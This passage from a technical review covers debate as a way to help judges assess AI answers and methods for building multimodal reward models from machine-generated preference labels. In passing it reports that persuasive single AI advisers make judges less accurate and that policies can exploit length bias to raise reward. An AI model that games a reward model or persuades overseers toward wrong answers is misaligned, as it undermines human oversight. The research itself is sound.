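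The two studies compared debate with different alternatives. Without debate, Parrish and colleagues' judges could still use the story and excerpts, while Michael and colleagues' judges had to depend on one unreliable adviser. An annotator facing a 96,000-word document is closer to the second situation. But neither study shows that debate works better than a good selection of excerpts from both sides when the judge cannot read the whole text.

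Debate used the judge's time efficiently, as the debaters revealed only 3.5% of a story on average. The same share of a 96,000-word document would be about 3,400 words, or 14 minutes of reading. But the stories were only about a twentieth as long, and a longer document may need a larger or smaller share.

Michael and colleagues also examined why judges made mistakes. When judges consulted a single adviser, 52% of their mistakes involved failing to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. Adding an opposing debater helps with this only if that debater finds and uses the missing evidence. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater left out something important. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument, and in 25%, the judge stopped after one round. The debate percentages come from only about two dozen mistakes, and one mistake could have several causes. Facts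 spread across a document are likely to be especially difficult, because a debater has to fit them into short quotations and explain how they connect.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after consulting a single AI adviser. GPT-4 quoted less of the story, often repeated quotations and was poor at defending wrong answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that selecting for more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while selecting for more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. This matters for reward models because training a policy on human approval can also make it more persuasive.

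Several newer studies test debate on subjects other than long texts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, while AI judges prompted to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates about scientific and technological discoveries raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weaker AI judges did not improve, so a cheap model may not be able to replace the annotator. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports better results for weak judges, but in a different arrangement, where a critic helps the judge check an answer and the verdict serves as a training reward.

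The QuALITY experiments all use questions with one correct answer, so researchers can tell when a debate has misled the judge. Preference pairs are often less clear-cut. Two summaries of a novel may both be accurate but leave out different things, so the judge has to decide which omission matters more.

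## Can multimodal preference labels be made without human annotators?

Developers can now build large multimodal preference datasets without asking anyone to compare responses. A stronger model can rank the responses, or a checking program can test the facts in each one. Developers can also use a model or a simple program to make a correct response worse, so they know in advance which version is better. These methods all cost far less than human labels, but each produces different kinds of errors. They also still depend on people indirectly, through human-written captions, human-made lists of the objects in photographs, or judge models trained on human feedback.

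### A stronger model as the annotator

In *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4V in place of human annotators. They gathered 82,400 prompts about 67,000 images and collected responses to each prompt from at least four of 12 vision-language models. They gave GPT-4V the image, the prompt and the responses, and it rated each response for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. This produced 399,400 pairs. For training, they treated the response with the higher average rating as preferred and discarded ties. The ratings cost $0.004 per prompt, or about $330 in total. Sun and colleagues paid people $0.30 per comparison, and at that price the same number of pairs would have cost about $120,000.

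On a sample of 200 comparisons, GPT-4V agreed with human annotators 76% of the time, as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Even with equal agreement rates, GPT-4V and human annotators can make different kinds of errors. Mistakes made by different people partly cancel out over a large dataset, but a single model repeats the same mistake throughout, and a reward model trained on its labels learns that mistake as if it were a preference.

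Li, Xie and colleagues warn that GPT-4V may favor long answers that are inaccurate. Its ratings for faithfulness and helpfulness also had nearly the same distribution, which suggests that it gave helpful-seeming answers credit for being faithful too. GPT-4V also rated its own responses, giving them an average of 4.70 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for the next-best model. It probably was the best of the 12 models, but we can't tell from the ratings how much of its lead is favoritism. Two control runs suggest that the labels contain more than these biases. The researchers trained one policy with the longest response always labeled as preferred and another with GPT-4V's response always preferred. Both did worse overall than the policy trained on the actual ratings.

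### Checking one claim at a time

Rating a whole response is hard for weaker models, so *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives them an easier task. A language model splits each response into separate factual claims and turns each claim into a question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" An open vision-language model looks at the image and answers yes or no. Each response loses a point for every claim where "no" is more likely than "yes", and the one of the two that loses fewer points is labeled as preferred.

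Both responses in a pair come from the same model and prompt, with only the random seed changed, so their style is similar. The researchers also dropped pairs until the preferred and rejected responses differed by less than one word in average length. When they replaced the preferred responses with human-written corrections, the trained policy mentioned nonexistent objects in 25.7% of its descriptions, compared with 10.1% when both responses came from the model. The human corrections were more accurate but also differed in style, and the policy probably learned some of the style difference instead of the accuracy.

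Human evaluators accepted 96.7% of the pairs that a 34-billion-parameter labeler produced this way, but only 66.7% when the same labeler rated whole responses. An evaluator accepted a pair if the preferred response was at least as good as the other. Because ties counted as acceptances, these figures are higher than ordinary agreement rates. The VLFeedback pairs scored 92.3% on this measure.

The labeler misses omissions, as people do when they check a response claim by claim. It can also approve false claims, most likely when it is the same model as the policy or has a similar image encoder.

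### Two judges and a rubric

*Omni-RRM* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extended machine labeling to video and audio. The researchers had a stronger and a weaker model answer each prompt, then asked two AI judges, GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-1.5-Pro, to compare the answers. Each judge scored both answers from 0 to 10, named the better one, and justified its choice under five headings: fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety. The researchers discarded a pair if the judges disagreed about which answer was better. They kept about 17,000 pairs for images, 12,200 for video and 11,800 for audio.

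Depending on the models and the medium, a judge favored the weaker model's answer in 2% to 32% of pairs, so always labeling the stronger model's answer as preferred would sometimes have mislabeled many pairs. A 7-billion-parameter reward model that learned to write the justifications averaged 71.8% accuracy on image, video and audio tests, compared with 64.4% for one trained without them.

Requiring two judges to agree removes mistakes that only one of them makes, but if both make the same mistake, the pair stays in the dataset with a high-confidence label. The audio results are less informative than the image results. Kong and colleagues found no suitable test of preferences about real audio, so they converted text prompts to synthetic speech and kept the human labels from the written versions. The model's 66.8% accuracy on this test can't show how well it handles background noise, accents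 or tone of voice.

### Damaging a correct answer

Developers can avoid judging which response is better by starting with a good one and making it worse. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) did this with a method called POVID, described in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*. They took 17,000 answers from an existing dataset, treated them as correct, and asked GPT-4V to insert plausible errors. In one example, the original answer describes two men in a small boat with a television. The altered version says they have fishing poles, which people in small boats often have but these men do not. GPT-4V also changed the attributes of objects, the relations between them and the steps of an argument.

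POVID also gets bad answers from the policy itself, by adding noise to the image during training so that the policy has to rely more on which things usually appear together. After "there are a knife and", for example, the policy may predict "fork" when the photograph shows a plate. The policy predicts each word from the correct preceding words, so the bad answer stays close to the good one. In Zhou and colleagues' own test, the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 66.8% to 31.8% with both sources of bad answers. Inserted errors alone reduced it to 39.6%, and noisy images alone to 50.4%.

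The method depends on the original answers being right. According to Li, Xie and colleagues, a language model generated that dataset from text descriptions of the images, so some of the "correct" answers probably contain errors. A model may also learn to spot the inserted errors, perhaps from the wording alone, which is also a risk with the errors that MM-RLHF's annotators added by hand.

### Changing a single fact

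In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a few lines of code instead of an expensive editor to make preference pairs. Their program changes a detail in a human-written caption of a web image, such as turning the red fence in "two brown horses beside a red fence" blue. The original caption is the preferred response and the altered one is the rejected response. A single processor core can make 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds. In the version of the dataset used for most experiments, about two thirds of the edits replaced words describing color, number, size or position. The rest reordered and dropped sentences, attached the end of another caption, or substituted the caption of a different image.

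Their reward model is also unusually small. They started with Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, and froze it, meaning that training did not change its parameters. As the model processes a caption, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. The researchers averaged the hidden states from one middle layer and added a linear head, which multiplies each number in the average by a learned weight and sums the results:

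s(x, q, y) = w · (1/|y|) Σₜ hₜ

Here x is the image, q the prompt, y the response, |y| its length in tokens, hₜ the hidden state at token t, and w the list of weights. Training changes only w, which has 2,048 numbers for the 2-billion-parameter (2B) model.

The loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula to every possible comparison within a small batch of B pairs:

L = (1/B²) Σᵢ Σⱼ −ln σ(β(sᵢ⁺ − sⱼ⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

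The score sᵢ⁺ belongs to the preferred caption in pair i, and sⱼ⁻ to the rejected caption in pair j. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how large a score gap produces a confident prediction. A batch of eight pairs gives 64 comparisons. Eight compare a preferred caption with its own altered copy, and the other 56 compare a preferred caption with the rejected caption from another pair.

### Why the rejected captions define the reward

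If the scores could take any form, the best possible score for the comparisons between different pairs would be

s*(x, q, y) = (1/β) ln [p⁺(y | x, q) / p⁻(y | x, q)] + constant

where p⁺ is the probability of finding the response y among the preferred captions and p⁻ the probability of finding it among the rejected ones. A high score therefore means that a response looks more like the preferred captions than like the rejected ones. Whatever separates the two groups becomes "quality", whether the developers intended it or not. A linear head can only approximate this ratio, but it has the same dependence on the training pairs.

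If every rejected caption comes from a different image, the reward model only has to recognize whether a caption fits the picture's topic. It doesn't have to learn to check details, such as whether the horses in the picture stand by a red fence or a blue one. Li, Fan and colleagues trained a model with rejected captions taken from other images. It reached 99% accuracy on the training task but 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, the predecessor of MMRB2, slightly below the untrained model's 56.3%.

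In another test, people had written the preferred captions and the policy had written the rejected ones. The head trained on these pairs scored 36.0% on the same benchmark, well below chance, and the captions it chose had more hallucinations than randomly chosen ones. It had learned to tell human writing from machine writing, which doesn't help, and can hurt, when a model wrote both responses.

Changing one fact in a caption to create the second version avoids most of this problem, because both captions then have the same author, style and usually length. Training can still favor the true version even if some of the originals are wrong. In a simplified model with β set to 1, if the original is right about the altered fact in 90% of pairs, ideal training would give the true version a score ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, higher than the false one.

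Length was still a problem because some edits shortened the captions. On the part of Multimodal RewardBench that tests for safety and bias, the 2B head scored 99.8% and the 8B head 18.7%. Although both heads were trained on the same pairs, the 2B head's scores tended to fall as responses got longer, while the 8B head's tended to rise. The researchers therefore excluded the safety and bias category when they compared heads.

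### How good is the cheap reward model?

On VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,247 preference pairs about images, the 32B version picked the preferred response 72.4% of the time, 6.6 percentage points more often than GPT-4o. The two scored about the same on Multimodal RewardBench and MMRB2. Training the head takes about a thousandth of the compute needed to train the whole model, not counting the passes through the frozen model that both require.

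The head's lead over GPT-4o comes entirely from hallucination pairs. It judged 81.0% of them correctly, compared with 67.6% for GPT-4o, according to figures in Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*. GPT-4o was ahead on reasoning, by 70.5% to 66.3%, and on general requests, by 49.1% to 47.5%. Hallucination pairs make up 60% of the benchmark and resemble the pairs that trained the head, so they raise its overall score.

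GPT-4o, released in 2024, is also an old baseline. On MMRB2, the head averaged 59.9%, while the same Qwen3-VL model reached 64.6% when prompted to act as a judge. The best AI judge that Hu and colleagues tested reached about 76%.

The method also uses some labeled data, because the researchers chose which layer to read using Multimodal RewardBench. In the 4B model, the best layer was six below the top and beat the last layer by 5.8 points. In the 8B and 32B models, the best layer was twelve below the top. The researchers didn't use VL-RewardBench or MMRB2 to choose the layer, so those benchmarks are fairer tests.

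Reward models with similar scores on one benchmark can still have different strengths. In a further experiment, Li, Fan and colleagues sorted the edited captions by how much each edit lowered the score from CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text matches an image. The split was crude, because CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens and missed many edits simply because they came late in the caption. They trained one 2B head on the edits that CLIP detected best and another on those it detected worst. The two heads scored 59.7% and 60.3%, respectively, on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench. On VL-RewardBench, however, the head trained on the worst-detected edits was better at judging hallucinations (78.4% against 72.0%) and worse on reasoning (56.8% against 63.4%).

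### Choosing among real responses

The researchers then used their heads for best-of-N, with 16 responses per prompt. In one set of photographs, 34.6% of the captions that the 2B policy wrote by default mentioned an absent object, compared with 37.6% of those the 8B head chose. A perfect choice among the 16 would have reduced the rate to 6.6%. The heads were better at distinguishing a caption from an altered copy than at finding the most truthful of 16 different captions. When the researchers added copies of captions, each with one planted error, every scorer they tested ranked the original above its copy at least 93% of the time.

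For questions with definite answers, the results depended on how often the policy's most common answer was right. On two standard benchmarks of mathematics and exam questions, majority voting, which picks that answer, scored 1.4 to 3.8 points higher than the head. On a harder set, where the 8B policy often repeated the same wrong answer, majority voting got 66.8% right and the 2B head got 77.6%. Training accounts for little of that gain, because choosing the response to which an untrained model assigned the highest probability got 76.0%.

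### Labels from a checking program

Edited captions contain errors that a program inserted. To train on errors the policy itself makes, Li, Fan and colleagues had it write several responses to each prompt and used programs to mark them right or wrong. The programs compared answers to questions with the known answers and checked captions with CHAIR, a measure that compares the objects mentioned in a caption with a list of those in the photograph. The researchers then retrained the head on 3,462 pairs of right and wrong responses.

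The captions that the new head chose mentioned absent objects 5.1 percentage points less often than the policy's default captions (95% confidence interval, 3.1 to 7.1 points). On caption prompts held out of training, the reduction was 4.1 points. But the head's accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. The benchmark pairs contain other models' responses and cover kinds of requests that the new training pairs did not. A developer choosing by benchmark score would have picked the head that was worse at selecting captions.

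The same approach worked for generated pictures. An object detector checked whether each picture had the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions, and the researchers trained a head on 3,000 of the resulting pairs. Pictures chosen by this head as the best of 12 passed the detector's check 5.4 percentage points more often than pictures chosen at random, though the confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 10.3.

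A checking program can only label what it can test. CHAIR recognizes a fixed list of common objects, so it misses a wrong color or an invented action, and a caption can avoid errors by mentioning fewer objects. The detector would pass a picture with the right number of people even if every hand had six fingers. The researchers also measured their gains with the same programs that had supplied the labels, so the results show only a reduction in the kinds of errors those programs detect.

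When the policy itself was trained on the checked pairs with DPO, the labels had no clear benefit. The share of captions that mentioned absent objects fell from 44.6% to 41.4%, compared with 41.2% when the preferred responses were chosen at random.

### Judges that train themselves

Lin and colleagues improved a judge without using a stronger model or human preference labels. They used Llama-3.2-11B, an open vision-language model, in every role. For descriptions and other long answers, the model wrote a response, then a version with deliberate, significant errors. For questions with short answers, it answered 16 times. The most common answer became the preferred response if it appeared at least five times, and a different answer became the rejected response.

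The model then judged each pair in both orders and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers kept the reasoning only if the verdict matched the constructed label both times, trained the model on it, and repeated the process. The share of judgments they could keep rose from 19% to 43%. After four rounds, the model's average accuracy on VL-RewardBench had risen from 38.3% to 53.8%, about the same as a 90B model from the same family but well below GPT-4o's 62.4%.

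Judges trained on majority-vote labels did better than judges trained on labels from the datasets' correct answers. The main reason seems to be that voting left more usable examples, because the advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same number of examples for both. Lin and colleagues also point out that a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, such as style, so a correct answer key doesn't guarantee good training examples.

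A model that trains on its own judgments can get better at using what it has already learned, but it cannot detect a mistake that it makes consistently. If it misreads the same chart in most of its attempts, majority voting selects the misreading. This training also improves only what the examples cover. Accuracy on safety questions rose only from 31.7% to 32.9% because the researchers had not generated harmful responses. On captions for a more varied set of images, accuracy at recognizing the correct response fell from 58% to 52%.

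*Self-Evolving Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment via Voting and Ranking* (Wen, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to teach a model to rank pictures by quality. Voting seems riskier for this task, since a model's votes can be consistent without matching people's taste.

### Low cost and inherited errors

Human evaluation is a more independent check on these methods than another AI judge. Yu, Zhang and colleagues had people look for hallucinations in 146 responses from each of several policies. The table shows the share of responses in which people found hallucinations, before and after preference training.

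| Policy and training data | Source of labels | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat with VLFeedback | GPT-4V ratings | 61.0% | 54.1% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B with POVID | Deliberate damage | 67.1% | 67.8% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B with RLAIF-V | Claim checks by a larger open model | 67.1% | 44.5% |
| OmniLMM 12B with RLAIF-V | Claim checks by the same model | 52.7% | 35.6% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the improvement from VLFeedback could be partly chance. POVID shows no improvement, despite the large drop in Zhou and colleagues' own test, which counted only mentions of objects absent from the image. The claim checks did much better, although the researchers who invented that method also ran this evaluation. OmniLMM's result is the most surprising, since the model improved by checking its own claims and had fewer hallucinations than GPT-4V (45.9%). Evidently, a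 model can catch some of the errors in its long answers when it answers a single question at a time.

Cheap public datasets also make it easier to contaminate tests. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench overlap with RLAIF-V's training data. Fully trained models whose training data included RLAIF-V scored 80% on those pairs, compared with 60% to 64% for models trained without it. The advantage disappeared on the remaining pairs.

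Machine labels are cheap enough to leave money for checking them. At $0.30 per comparison, people could judge 1,000 of VLFeedback's pairs for about $300, slightly less than it cost to have GPT-4V rate the whole dataset. If developers sort the cases where people and GPT-4V disagree by length, topic and the model that wrote each response, they can find consistent biases that an overall agreement rate of 76% would not show.

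## How are multimodal reward models trained?

Most developers start with a vision-language model and train it further on preference pairs. They choose whether it produces a single score, a written critique followed by a score, a reasoned verdict on two responses, or scores on several criteria. This choice determines how much compute each judgment takes and how much of the judgment a person can check. Its effect on accuracy is less clear because the same design has scored very differently in different papers.

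### A scalar reward model from start to finish

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, looked for the best recipe for a scalar reward model by varying one ingredient at a time. They started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and gave it a scoring head with two layers:

r(x, y) = w · SiLU(W h), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z)

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the prompt x and the response y inside the model, and W and w contain weights learned in training. SiLU acts on each number separately, leaving large positive numbers almost unchanged and bringing large negative ones close to zero.

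The training data consists of 2.8 million preference pairs from seven public datasets. About 2 million come from MMPR, a multimodal dataset. RLAIF-V contributes 83,000 pairs, and a mixture that includes MM-RLHF and VLFeedback contributes 200,000. The other four datasets contain only text and make up about a fifth of the total.

The researchers trained the model by minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, updating its parameters after every 128 pairs, so one pass through the data takes about 22,000 updates. They tried four learning rates, which control the size of each update, and used 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The trained model picked the preferred response in 82.2% of pairs on VL-RewardBench and 72.8% on Multimodal RewardBench.

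### Which ingredients mattered

The choice of data made the biggest difference. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time, accuracy on VL-RewardBench ranged from 35.9% with SHP, a text-only dataset, to 78.7% with MMPR. MMPR and RLAIF-V raised accuracy on hallucination pairs above 90%, while the text-only sets helped most with safety and mathematics. None of the datasets helped much with judging code, and the finished model got 50.3% of coding pairs right, which is no better than guessing.

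The backbone, the model that developers start from, also affected performance, but its family mattered more than its size. On multimodal tests, reward models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 80.2%, compared with 72.1% for those built on InternVL3-8B. On text-only tests, the InternVL3-8B models did better, scoring 76.8% compared with 63.0%. Increasing the size of the Qwen2.5-VL backbone from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the multimodal average only from 77.9% to 81.1%. The researchers didn't test models with 72 billion parameters or more.

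Changing the head from one layer to two, with SiLU in between, raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 71.2% to 76.5%. Heads with three, four and five layers scored 71.4%, 69.1% and 73.5%. This uneven pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs caused some of the variation. Two layers with no activation function between them can compute only what a single layer can, yet the two versions scored 90.0% and 87.1% on a small test drawn from MM-RLHF, which also suggests an effect of chance.

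Two common additions to the loss did not help. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, both scores in a pair can drift upward or downward together. A penalty on the square of their sum keeps them centered near zero, but accuracy fell as the researchers gave the penalty more weight. Dividing each score by the logarithm of the response's length, which is meant to counter a bias toward long responses, brought no improvement. Length bias could still cause problems in reinforcement learning, where a policy can keep making its responses longer to earn a higher score. A fixed set of test pairs can't reveal this.

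### Writing a critique before scoring

A scalar reward model outputs only a score, even when its training data includes reasons for the ratings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained MM-RLHF-Reward on the explanations that MM-RLHF's annotators gave for their ratings. The model keeps its word-predicting layer and adds a scoring head. It first writes a critique of a response, and the head then computes a score from the prompt, the response and the critique.

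Training minimizes the sum of the usual next-word prediction loss on the critique and the Bradley-Terry loss on the scores. During training, the scoring head receives critiques based on the annotators' explanations, because the model's own critiques are unreliable at first. After training, it receives only the critiques that the model writes.

The annotators had written brief critiques, so the researchers used GPT-4o to expand them without adding new claims. The reward model reportedly ranked all the responses to a question correctly 50% of the time when trained without critiques, 57% with the original critiques and 67% with the expanded ones. However, the published percentages imply a test of only 46 questions, so the gain from expanding the critiques amounts to five questions. The results by category for the version without critiques also add up to about 57%, not 50%, so the original critiques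 may not have helped at all.

The figure rose to 87% when the scoring head received the human critiques during the test as well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues conclude that good critiques are essential to good scores. But the annotators wrote these critiques to justify the ratings the model had to predict, so the critiques already contained much of the answer.

The design also depends on the quality of the critiques it learns from. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues rebuilt it with critiques written by GPT-4o, it averaged 62.8% across VL-RewardBench's three categories, while a plain scalar model trained on the same pairs averaged 75.6%.

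### Learning to judge by trial and error

A generative reward model can learn by imitating written judgments, but people have written few detailed ones. Alternatively, the reward model can be trained as the policy in reinforcement learning. It writes its own reasoning and is rewarded when its verdict matches the human preference label.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* to train UnifiedReward-Think, which judges generated pictures and videos as well as written answers about them. GPT-4o first wrote detailed comparisons for a small set of image pairs. The researchers trained their model to imitate the comparisons that reached the right verdict, mainly to teach it the format. The model then judged a much larger and more varied set of pairs, and they trained it on its own reasoning wherever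 its verdict was right. They then used the pairs it misjudged for reinforcement learning.

In that last stage, each judgment receives two rewards, both either 0 or 1. The format reward is 1 if the reasoning and the answer each appear between the required tags. The accuracy reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label.

The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model judge the same pair several times and compares the results with one another. Each judgment receives an advantage:

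advantage = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the label says that response A is better, and the model produces these four judgments:

| Judgment | Format reward | Accuracy reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct format, chooses A | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.90 |
| Correct format, chooses A | 1 | 1 | 2 | +0.90 |
| Correct format, chooses B | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.30 |
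| Missing tags | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.51 |

The average reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83. Training makes the words of the first two judgments more likely and those of the other two less likely. GRPO limits the effect of any large change in a judgment's probability, and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

If all four judgments of a pair earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair. Pairs that the model judges correctly every time therefore waste computation. Using pairs that the model has already misjudged makes identical rewards less likely.

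*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that UnifiedReward-Think reached 71.5% accuracy on VL-RewardBench, compared with 62.8% for its predecessor, UnifiedReward, which gives only short justifications. Wang, Li and colleagues found that UnifiedReward-Think also beat earlier reward models when it gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning. Developers could save time by skipping the written reasoning, but they would lose the explanation.

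### When the reasoning and the verdict disagree

An accuracy reward reinforces a correct verdict even if the reasoning supports the other response. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, observed this while training a similar model, which would reason that response 2 was better and then answer "1". When that answer matched the label, training reinforced the inconsistency.

They therefore had a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, check whether the reasoning and the verdict agreed, and used this formula:

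reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

Each term is 1 or 0. A correct, consistent and properly formatted judgment receives 2, and a correct but inconsistent one receives 1.5. A wrong verdict receives at most 0.5, however consistent it is, so the model can't compensate by arguing coherently for the worse response. The consistency check covers only whether the reasoning agrees with the verdict, so a judgment that misreads a chart but picks the right response can still receive the full reward.

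Zhang, Lu and colleagues also had trouble with the advantages in Reinforce++, their starting algorithm, which standardizes rewards over a whole batch instead of over judgments of one pair. Late in training, a batch might contain 255 correct judgments and one mistake. The standard deviation is then so small that the mistake gets an advantage of about −16, which can destabilize the model. Their modified version, StableReinforce, ignores any advantage more than three standard deviations from the average. It also caps extreme changes in probability before they enter the loss. In the example, however, the filter would discard the batch's only mistake, which is its most informative judgment.

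Training with the original algorithm collapsed, and the model produced garbled text. With both the filter and the cap, the model reached 71.9% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 64.8% when trained only to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning. Removing the filter lowered the result to 69.0%, and removing the cap lowered it to 67.4%.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers used the pairs on which GPT-4o had needed at least two attempts to match the labeled verdict or had failed three times. This selects difficult pairs but probably also mislabeled ones, since GPT-4o would disagree with a wrong label when it judged the pair correctly.

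Sampling 15 judgments and taking the majority verdict raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench to 76.5%, but used 15 times as much compute. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also report that at least one of the 15 judgments was right for nearly every pair. Because there are only two possible verdicts, 15 random guesses would almost always include a right one too, so this is weak evidence for their suggestion that the model could eventually classify every pair correctly.

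### Separate scores for separate criteria

A reward for the overall verdict doesn't show which criteria matter, which may be why R1-Reward improved on some criteria in Multi-Crit and got worse on others. VL-MDR, a model by Chen, Huang and colleagues, instead scores responses on specific criteria. It selects the criteria to suit each prompt from a list of 21, including object counting, object location, geometry, privacy and emotion.

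VL-MDR reads the prompt and the response in a single pass. From its internal state at the end of the prompt, before the response begins, it picks the three most relevant criteria and gives each a weight. From its state at the end of the response, it computes a score between 0 and 1 for each criterion. The final reward is the weighted sum:

R = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + α₃s₃, where the weights α add up to 1

Suppose the question is how many red cups stand to the left of a lamp, and the model gives counting a weight of 0.5, location 0.3 and attributes 0.2. A response that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on these criteria gets a weighted total of 0.83. A response that miscounts the cups and scores 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.63. The criteria and weights are the same for both responses because they depend only on the prompt.

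VL-MDR uses a margin loss instead of the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss is zero if the preferred response scores at least 0.3 higher than the other response. Otherwise, it equals the shortfall, so a lead of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.1. For pairs labeled as ties, the loss is the square of the difference between the two scores. Training applies the same rule to the individual criteria.

Three large vision-language models supplied the labels for the criteria. The researchers started with 414,000 existing pairs and kept the 321,000 on which all three models agreed with the original preference. This filter removes many labeling errors, but also pairs on which people were right and the models were wrong.

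In a comparison on 200,000 pairs, a single-score version reached 64.6% on VL-RewardBench, while the full model reached 70.8%. A version with 21 scores but no labels for the individual criteria reached 68.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on those labels. Selecting criteria for each prompt instead of using all 21 added only 1 percentage point. Accuracy was highest with three criteria per prompt, but the training labels also listed exactly three, so this doesn't show that three is best in general.

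### Preferences written in plain language

Even 21 criteria can't cover everything a user might want. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models to follow a preference written in ordinary language, such as a wish for muted colors or for an answer a child could follow. The ranking of the same two responses can then reverse when the stated preference changes.

One training set for multimodal reward models has 248,000 general response pairs from existing datasets and 69,000 instruction-tuning pairs that each come with a written preference. For each instruction-tuning pair, GPT-4o was given an existing pair and wrote a preference that favored one of the responses. Three other models checked that the label followed from the written preference. These examples train the reward model to judge responses by the written preference instead of a fixed idea of quality.

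The training pairs cover text answers, answers about images, generated images and generated video. Audio and 3D objects appear only in Jin and colleagues' benchmark, which has 3,725 pairs across nine tasks. Three doctoral students wrote its criteria and labeled the pairs. The benchmark shows each 3D object as pictures from several angles, so it can also test models that don't accept 3D input.

The main version is a scalar model built on MiniCPM-o-2.6, an omni-modal model. It receives the written preference as part of its instructions and is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, while the image and audio encoders stay frozen. With ties excluded, training raised accuracy on the benchmark from 62.2% to 73.7%. With ties included, accuracy was 65.4% with the instruction-tuning pairs and 58.7% without them, so training on criteria written by GPT-4o evidently prepared the model for criteria written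 by people.

General models can also follow written preferences without this training. On the seven tasks that don't involve audio, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 76.7% and the open model Gemma-3-27B 75.3%, slightly more than the scalar model's 74.5%. Jin and colleagues also used GRPO to train a generative version on only 10,000 pairs, which raised its average on these tasks from 67.4% to 69.7%.

### One scorer or several

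A unified reward model can learn from more data than a specialized one, which matters most where preference data is scarce. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025), which introduced UnifiedReward, reports that joint training on image and video tasks made up for a shortage of labels for generated video. UnifiedReward also outperformed VisionReward, which uses separate models for images and video. But the two projects used different data, so joint training may not be the only reason.

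Jin and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training the same base model on different parts of their data. The version trained only on generated images and video judged images with 58.9% accuracy and video with 64.8%, counting ties. The version trained on all the data scored 58.4% and 64.1%. Adding the other tasks therefore lowered accuracy on images and video by less than a percentage point, while raising it from 52.3% to 75.3% on text answers and from 45.8% to 60.2% on answers about images.

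Specialized models can still be better at their own task. The table shows accuracy on Jin and colleagues' benchmark, excluding ties. PickScore and HPSv2 (Human Preference Score, version 2) score generated images.

| Task | HPSv2 | PickScore | UnifiedReward | Omni-Reward (scalar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 49.2% | 49.2% | 68.6% | 85.8% |
| Answers about images | 55.1% | 53.5% | 59.8% | 72.8% |
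| Generated images | 73.7% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 67.1% |
| Generated video | 73.6% | 76.0% | 79.8% | 72.8% |
| Edited images | 60.9% | 57.5% | 46.9% | 65.7% |

HPSv2 was the best of the four models on generated images, although some of the test images come from the dataset used to develop it. It did no better than chance on text answers. UnifiedReward scored highest on video but below chance on edited images, so a model that handles several tasks may not be reliable on a new one.

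Multimodal reward models are also weak on text-only tasks. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a vision-language model and text-only language models of similar size on the same text pairs, and the text-only models judged text better. Adding multimodal pairs to the vision-language model's training didn't close the gap. They recommend sending text-only prompts to a separate text reward model.

### Accuracy, cost and legibility

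Zhang, Yang and colleagues also compared the main designs using the same 200,000 pairs and backbone. Each figure is an average over the benchmark's categories.

| Design | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 75.6% | 64.5% |
| Generative, verdict only | 73.1% | 69.3% |
| Generative with reasoning, before reinforcement learning | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Generative with reasoning, after reinforcement learning (R1-Reward) | 71.4% | 82.2% |

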